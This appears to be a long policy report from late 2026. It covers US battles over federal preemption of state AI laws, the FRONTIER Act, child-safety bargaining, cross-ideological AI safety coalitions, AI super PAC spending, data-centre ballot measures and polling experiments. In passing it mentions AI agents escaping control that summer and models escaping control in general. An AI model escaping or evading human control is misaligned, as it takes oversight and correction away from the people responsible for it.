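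Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some leftover broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". This revived Cruz's threat without a vote in Congress. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child-safety laws alone.

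A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Congress must pass a statute, or a court must find that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has made this argument at every stage. In July 2026, for example, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority.

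Pressure can change a state law before a court rules, though. The Justice Department and xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC objected that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 after complaints from local businesses.

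### A three-year override in return for audits

By March 2026, the White House was trying to win votes in Congress again. In its legislative framework, it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, but told Congress to leave general child-protection laws in place, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Around the same time, Blackburn released a much broader draft bill, which, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), included KOSA and would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also phase out Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

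In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made safety advocates their first serious offer. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and their internal use of models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have required audits twice a year, which SB 53 does not.

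Reports disagreed about whether the draft would override state frontier-safety laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not, but Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead. Her office also confirmed that the draft would override AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The same clause would therefore have deprived safety advocates of SB 53 and creators of one of their few sources of information about training.

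Unions, consumer groups and many House Democrats opposed the draft within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and parts of the industry disliked it too. Safety groups faced a harder choice. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

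### Children's safety as payment

The White House was already negotiating its own trade with Blackburn. Besides the NO FAKES Act, the package they discussed in June 2026 contained three main benefits for people other than AI developers:

- The Senate version of KOSA would make online platforms take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children from features such as endless scrolling, and switch on their strictest protections for children by default.
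- The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check users' ages and involve parents in downloads.
- Other age-verification rules might cover pornography websites.

Blackburn's office told Axios that it was not offering "blanket pre-emption" in return. She wanted to override state laws only on subjects the package covered. When White House staff briefed child-safety groups in June, however, two of their five points were about preempting state AI laws, including rules on social media, parental consent and chatbots for minors. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the meeting. A White House official replied that the administration had no position on those proposals.

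The value of the bargain depended on the scope of the override. A state with a law protecting children from chatbots might lose it in exchange for a federal duty that covered only social media. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said he and his colleagues would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected. Several groups waited to see the wording before endorsing anything.

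Meta reportedly dropped its opposition, partly because of preemption and partly because the app store bill would move some responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google. This made some of the campaigners more suspicious. One advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta could accept the bill, it was probably not a version she wanted. In Yandle's theory, a profit-seeking ally is an asset to a moral campaign, but these campaigners took Meta's support as a sign that something might be wrong with the text.

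Supporters of preemption also had doubts about the trade. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called a deal on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because it thought the child-safety bills would restrict speech. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) objected to tying the subjects together. White House officials disagreed among themselves about how broad the override should be.

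Meanwhile, House Republicans were advancing a child-safety package without the Senate's duty of care, which Blackburn considered essential. The House passed the package in late June (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). It was not an AI bill, but it prompted the same argument about state laws. Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) reported that Trump met Cruz and Blackburn on 20 July to discuss a combined AI package that included the Senate's KOSA. By then, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

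On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote. Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, celebrated it as a victory for parents. Any progress KOSA makes on its own weakens the White House's offer, because KOSA's supporters have less reason to give up state AI laws to get the bill passed. But committee approval was a modest step. In 2024, the full Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, and House leaders never let it reach a final vote.

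### Who could stop a dangerous model

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier-safety part of their draft. They introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties would increase with the developer's size:

| Developer | Duties |
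|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

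A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a power that SB 53 does not include. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the secretary renewed it. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

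The bill also has weaknesses. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. The commerce secretary would be the only federal official able to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a reluctant secretary could leave that power unused.

The FRONTIER Act's override is much narrower than the June draft's. The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, which would displace the main parts of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. Florida's and California's consumer-protection suits against OpenAI could therefore probably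 continue, as could the No Robo Bosses Act. AB 2013 also appears safe, because it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk. But Trahan's summary mentions no three-year limit, so the narrower override might be permanent.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had sided with OpenAI on fair use, endorsed the new version. This suggests that the narrower clause attracted support, though the escape of AI agents that summer had also made safety rules more popular.

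In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican leader), and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) discussed another version. Their bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked unsafe releases, subject to a challenge in federal court, and the bill would have overridden state AI laws. The senators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the safety tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report that relied mainly on unnamed aides and a lobbyist.

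These talks provide the best evidence that a proxy dispute took time away from safety legislation. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on an AI bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, though he may also have lacked the votes. Whatever his reason, a delay of a few weeks mattered because so few working days remained. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would do nothing about AI before the elections except perhaps pass a weak measure on electricity costs.

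Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, used thresholds similar to the FRONTIER Act's but made it harder for the government to suspend a model. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a released model can help people design a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the model on a preliminary finding, and the developer would argue its case while the model was unavailable. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first, and the model would remain available in the meantime. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, so the delay might be only a few days, but people could use the model to do serious harm in that time.

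The argument for Anthropic's approach is that a judge would protect developers from political abuse, which the company had reason to fear given its disputes with the administration. Safety advocates objected that the draft would also override SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the preemption clause and reconsider the risk thresholds.

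### What each group would have gained or lost

The entries for the White House offer and the Senate talks depend on news reports of private negotiations, so they are less certain than the others.

| Package | Safety advocates | Creators | Child-safety groups | Unions | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Lose state safety laws | Lose state likeness laws | Lose state chatbot laws | Lose state workplace AI laws | Gains ten years without most state AI rules |
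| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 2025 | Lose state laws for five years | Probably keep likeness laws | Probably keep child-safety laws | Lose state laws for five years | Gains most of the ban |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Gain audits, lose state laws for three years | Lose training-data summaries | Keep laws on how people use AI | Keep laws on how employers use AI | Gains one standard, accepts audits |
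| White House offer, June 2026 | Lose state laws, gain nothing | Gain NO FAKES | Gain KOSA, may lose state laws | Actors gain NO FAKES | Gains an override, accepts KOSA |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Gain audits and a power to halt models, lose state frontier laws | Keep state laws | Keep state laws | Keep state laws | Gains one frontier standard, accepts strict duties |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Gain a power to block models, lose state laws | No reported gain | No reported gain | No reported gain | Gains an override, accepts a duty of care |
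| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Gain outside evaluators, lose SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Gains an override and limits on blocking models |

The White House offer closely resembles the winning package in the three-bloc example, which combined likeness rights with preemption. It excluded safety advocates, as in the example, but did not fully separate the other groups from them. Child-safety groups had state laws of their own to lose, unlike the bloc that defected in the example. The example also assumes that everyone who wants preemption will make concessions to get it, and some free-market supporters would not.

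Creators may have been easier to win over. SAG-AFTRA and the major record labels had supported NO FAKES for years, and OpenAI and YouTube had endorsed it, so the AI industry could offer it without giving up much. But a broad override could have ended AB 2013. The talks stalled before creators had to choose.

Blackburn's behaviour supports the bargaining account of coalitions better than Park and Tegmark's account based on misjudging a threat. In 2025, she named KOSA as a condition for preemption. A year later, the White House offered KOSA and she began to negotiate, though her opinion of technology companies had not obviously changed.

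Safety advocates gained the most from the proposals after 2025, at least on paper. The original ban contained no federal safety duties, while later bills offered audits and then a power to halt models. Supporters of preemption seem to have had to offer more because earlier attempts failed. Bullock points to a competing explanation, that the White House began to take AI's security risks seriously after Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model in April 2026. Both probably mattered, with the new dangers leading legislators to want federal rules and the earlier defeats forcing supporters of preemption to accept them.

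### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere. A strict law in California therefore affects people in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislators. If the model escapes control or helps somebody build a weapon, the damage is unlikely to stay in one state.

The federal government is also better equipped for some of the work. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that no state agency has. A federal order could halt a model nationwide, and federal officials can negotiate with other countries. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also say uniform rules would give companies more certainty, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

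The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. The frontier laws apply to only a few very large developers, which can afford the lawyers. The complaint is stronger for a small company facing dozens of different state rules on chatbots, hiring and labels.

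Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. The main argument against a national standard is that if researchers later discovered a new danger, no state could act on it, and Congress might take years to update the law. A standard that expired unless Congress renewed it would reduce this problem but give developers less certainty.

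People who disagree about much else have proposed similar limits on preemption. Steinhauser, worried about loss of control, and Cochrane, worried about children, both wanted federal law to override state protections only as far as it replaced them with its own. The conservative lawyer Thayer (2026) argued in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* that Congress must earn preemption. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting this condition, since it overrides state laws only on three subjects that it regulates itself.

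### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and will control it from January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law does.

A federal floor would let states pass successors to SB 53 but deny companies much of the uniformity they want. It would also lead to disputes over which law is more protective. A state law requiring incident reports within 24 hours would clearly be stricter than a federal law allowing 72. But if the state law required more frequent audits and let companies choose friendlier auditors, a court might have to decide which difference mattered more.

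Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavier regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a safety law that Trump firmly opposes. Trump must offer something in return to get preemption of state laws through a Democratic House. The most likely agreement therefore pairs safety duties with at least some preemption, and state laws stay in force until it passes.

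Future votes on such packages will be hard to interpret, as past ones have been. The House vote in May 2025 was on a whole budget, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the AI ban was in the bill she supported. Only the 99–1 vote was on preemption alone, and the majority included senators who wanted strong AI rules and others who wanted to save broadband grants or the rest of the budget. Even the one vote to keep the ban is ambiguous, because it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill. The committee's voice vote on KOSA left no record of individual votes. Statements that senators make before they know which side will win are better evidence, particularly when they say what they want in exchange for their support, as Blackburn did.

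## Left-right alliances, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Most of the bargaining over preemption happened in private, but campaigners outside Congress published their demands. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster who once advised President Trump, spoke on the same stage in Washington in favour of more human control over AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, hosted the event. Max Tegmark, who modelled divided movements with Peter Park, is one of its founders.

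### A declaration that many groups could sign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had spent months assembling the alliance. Conservative, progressive and religious groups drafted principles in workshops and met in New Orleans in January to approve them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026) contains 33 principles. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Others call for off-switches on powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

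The supporters rarely appear on the same list. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA. Individual supporters include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

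Signatories commit to little, because they agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. None of the principles mentions copyright, union bargaining, age verification, preemption or data centres. SAG-AFTRA signed even though none specifically protects performers from digital replicas. Leaving out these subjects probably attracted more signatories, but it also makes the list poor evidence of support for any particular bill.

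The Future of Life Institute's own poll has a similar weakness. In February, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83 per cent. Hardly any politician argues the opposite, so the result gives little idea of which controls voters would accept or what they would give up for them.

### Where the demands agree and differ

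In May, Humans First, a group with separate organisers for the left and the right, made a more specific demand in a letter to Trump. In it, more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, the Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer and dozens of pastors, asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment, Axios reported. They wanted him to do this by executive order, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Three days after news of the letter, Trump cancelled the signing of a much weaker order that relied on voluntary controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*.

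The Alliance for a Better Future is more uniformly conservative. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Heritage Foundation think tank and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026.

Moms for Liberty and the American Federation of Teachers are a less likely pair. Moms for Liberty campaigns to remove race and LGBTQ themes from schools, and the union represents many of the teachers the group criticises. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said the two groups "haven't gotten along on almost anything" but agreed about the danger chatbots pose to children. *Conservative group, teacher’s union team up on chatbots* (Jones, 2026) mentions no bill that both support.

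| Campaign | Main demand | Preferred route | Where allies could part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-human declaration | No superintelligence until scientists and the public agree | Left open | Whether to ban models or license them |
| Humans First letter | Testing and government approval before release | Executive order | Whether to trust Trump's officials with the decision |
| Sanders | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Act of Congress and a treaty with China | Whether to negotiate with China |
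| Bannon at the assembly | Cut China off from American AI, then regulate at home | Export restrictions first | Whether to negotiate with China |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Child-safety laws and AI guardrails | Federal and state lobbying | Which content counts as harmful |
| Moms for Liberty and the teachers' union | Protect children from chatbots | Left open | Which content counts as harmful |

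All of the campaigns distrust AI companies. The Humans First signatories wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Most also want either testing or protection for children.

The disagreements appear when someone has to write a rule. A licensing system would let a developer release an extremely capable model that passed the required tests, while a ban would prevent anyone from building it. A requirement that applies only before release would also not cover incidents such as July's attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. The declaration's review before development could have covered those models.

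An executive order might take effect sooner than a law, but the next president could revoke it. In 2025, Trump revoked an order from President Biden that had required some developers to report their safety tests.

Rules on content would strain the alliance further, because a law against "harmful" chatbot answers would have to define harm. Moms for Liberty and a teachers' union would probably disagree about a chatbot that discussed gender identity with a 14-year-old. Labour rights are an equally difficult subject for the alliance. The declaration calls for sharing AI's benefits broadly, which the AFL-CIO's technology institute and religious conservatives could both accept, but it doesn't mention the right to strike or to bargain over automation.

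### A treaty with China or a quarantine

At the September assembly, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. He demanded that China receive no chips, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

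Both proposals respond to the main Republican objection to a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that China would overtake the United States under a moratorium, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). A treaty would slow both countries, while a quarantine would slow China and might give the United States time to regulate. But pursuing both would be hard, because China would have little reason to agree to a pause with a country that was cutting off its chips. The United States could offer chips in return, but Bannon rules that out.

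Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill lists precursors because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. But a broader list would cover more ordinary products, which would make conservative votes harder to win.

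Bannon is not opposed to a ban in principle, since he signed FLI's earlier call to prohibit superintelligence as well as the declaration. Within a few months he put his name to both a prohibition and a system of government approval, which is another reason not to treat a signature as a commitment to one policy.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress. This looks like a more promising basis for an alliance, because the declaration already opposes systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and some of the mostly Republican attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October also want to restrict such systems.

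Bannon's demand on chips has made more progress in Congress than Sanders's treaty, though the assembly probably contributed little to that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter export controls after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links to China.

### Who built the alliances

AI safety organisations helped create several of these campaigns. An organiser told the newsletter Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had incubated Humans First, which is now independent. Employees of FLI and of the Alliance for Secure AI signed the Humans First letter. The Institute for Family Studies supported the declaration and joined the Alliance for a Better Future, and one of its senior fellows, Michael Toscano, signed the letter. Because of this overlap, the campaigns are much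 weaker evidence of a broad movement than they would be if unconnected groups had reached the same demands.

Conservative critics think the alliance is fake. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that two Center for AI Safety employees incorporated Humans First, and that the center received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. "EA" refers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work. The Dossier argues that the real aim is to control what AI systems may express.

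The account of Humans First's origins largely matches what the group's organiser said. The censorship charge has less support, because the letter was mostly about dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, although it also mentioned disinformation. The Dossier concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck held their views about AI before anyone recruited them.

In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf found similar views among conservatives with no obvious connection to safety groups. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws because it would have undone her state's protections for children. Some Christians object to AI because they believe God gave humans a special place in the world. Safety groups seem to have given these people an organisation and a common vocabulary rather than created their support.

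The critics on the left worry about what safety groups may help their new allies achieve. Humans First backs a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for a child to have a companion chatbot account. Spitfire News argues that such a law would probably force adults to prove their age too, creating databases that governments or hackers could abuse. At a Humans First meeting in New York, nearly everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Spitfire News also points out that Trump's administration and governors such as Ron DeSantis would enforce many of the laws left-wing members were helping to pass.

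Alexander McCoy, who organises the group's left-wing supporters, replied that the fight had given him "weird bedfellows", including people he disagreed with on almost everything else. This is a reasonable defence of the letter to Trump, since its signatories asked for one thing and could still disagree about the rest. It works less well for a package bill, where an ally's other aims also become law. To get frontier testing, a safety group might have to accept age checks that many of its supporters opposed.

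The clearest sign of the populist right's influence predates these campaigns. Woolf reports that Bannon and others contacted Senator Blackburn's office in outrage over her compromise with Ted Cruz on state AI laws. Their calls may help explain why she abandoned it before the 99–1 vote, though others were also pressing Republicans. The May letter had many more signatories, but they did not get the order they asked for.

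### What campaign money bought

Two rival networks paid for most of the campaigning on AI in the 2026 elections. Both used super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

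Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The two networks were therefore closer in funding than the usual picture of a rich industry and poor critics suggests. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, fits that picture better. It had about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents when it launched in June, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026).

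Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that none of it went towards federal elections. The condition may make little difference, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free up other donations for campaigning. As a non-profit, Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic, whom the public could not identify, had passed through it to super PACs. Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, but it also funds a non-profit that does not.

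Safety campaigners themselves disagree about this money. Humans First asks politicians to refuse donations from 11 AI companies, and Anthropic is on the list.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York City in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier-safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses slightly lower totals from election filings, but even on those figures the race accounted for about 42 per cent of the networks' primary spending.

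Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry network could claim to have punished the author of a law it disliked, but the winner was not an opponent of AI regulation. Public First outspent the network by nearly two to one and still lost. A single race with several candidates cannot show whether either side's advertisements changed the result.

Win rates are even less informative. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. Both networks could succeed so often because many of their candidates were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern for the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose candidates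 won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

By late October, according to Sledge, the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so support from a safety group evidently did not protect Republicans in a bad year for the party.

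Campaign money can also influence legislators who are never attacked but fear they could be. Spending records would not show that a senator had dropped an AI bill to avoid being attacked as Bores was. That threat is probably less credible after November, and Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

### Data centres as a borrowed frame

Voters could act against AI companies more directly by opposing data centers than by choosing a candidate. Local governments in the United States usually control land use, and states regulate water and electricity. The laws they apply were not written for AI, but training a model requires a building, power and often a lot of water for cooling.

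Electricity rates help explain why the issue spreads beyond a data centre's neighbours. When a large new customer needs power lines or generating plants, the utility normally recovers the cost through rates that a state commission approves. If the commission spreads that cost across all customers, households help pay for the infrastructure that serves the data centre.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that data centres featured in 41 local measures on 3 November and that voters chose restrictions in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them entirely. A constant 25 megawatts is roughly what 20,000 American homes use, and the largest AI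 sites need many times more. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, including those unrelated to AI.

These results are not a random sample of American opinion, because a data centre is more likely to reach the ballot where people already oppose one. But other evidence suggests that the opposition is widespread. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

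The bans impose firm duties on data-centre builders but none on AI developers as such. A town's ban applies whether the computers would train a frontier model or store photographs, and the developer can train the same model in another state or country. If enough places refuse data centres, construction will become slower and more expensive, much as environmental review made nuclear plants more expensive. That could give safety researchers more time, but it would not require developers to run any additional tests on the models they eventually trained.

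### Electricity bills or AI risk

Reports on the ballot measures mostly describe local and financial motives. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown since 2025.

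The exit polls do not separate these concerns from fear of AI itself. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters worried about power bills or about human extinction could have given that same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. That question is clearer, but people can oppose a nearby data centre because of its noise without having a view on the AI models it runs.

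It is also hard to tell how much the issue helped Democrats. In a poll published by Climate Power, an advocacy group, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on nearly every issue. Many people who had already decided to vote Democratic would presumably say they trusted the party on data centres too. A better measure would be whether Democrats gained more in districts with a proposed data centre than in similar districts without one.

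Candidates, at least, believed the issue mattered. Democrats who took tough positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", a line that appeals to people who want cheaper electricity. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff connected resentment of the industry to severe risk when he used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who warn that their own AI risks human extinction.

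Voters probably had both concerns, with energy bills and land use mattering more in the local measures and AI itself mattering more in how people judged national candidates. The balance matters because each concern leads to a different law. In September, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. A legislator could support it and tell voters that Congress had acted on AI without ever voting on model testing.

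According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. The Democratic House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one because it would take subjects away from their committees. Without a special committee, energy committees could deal with electricity costs fairly easily, while frontier safety would remain divided among several committees with other priorities.

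## Surveys, experiments and public comments

Experiments can separate concerns that exit polls mix together, because researchers randomly assign each participant a concern to read about. If the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute any sizeable difference between their answers to what they read.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms

Critics of AI safety work have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into a series of claims: that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and turns politicians' attention to future systems, so that present harms go unaddressed. The paper finds the investment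 claim weak. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the reasoning does not depend on that affiliation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories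 in the style of the *New York Times*, which would keep the tone consistent across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. Study 3, the largest of the three, repeated the earlier tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
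|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance.

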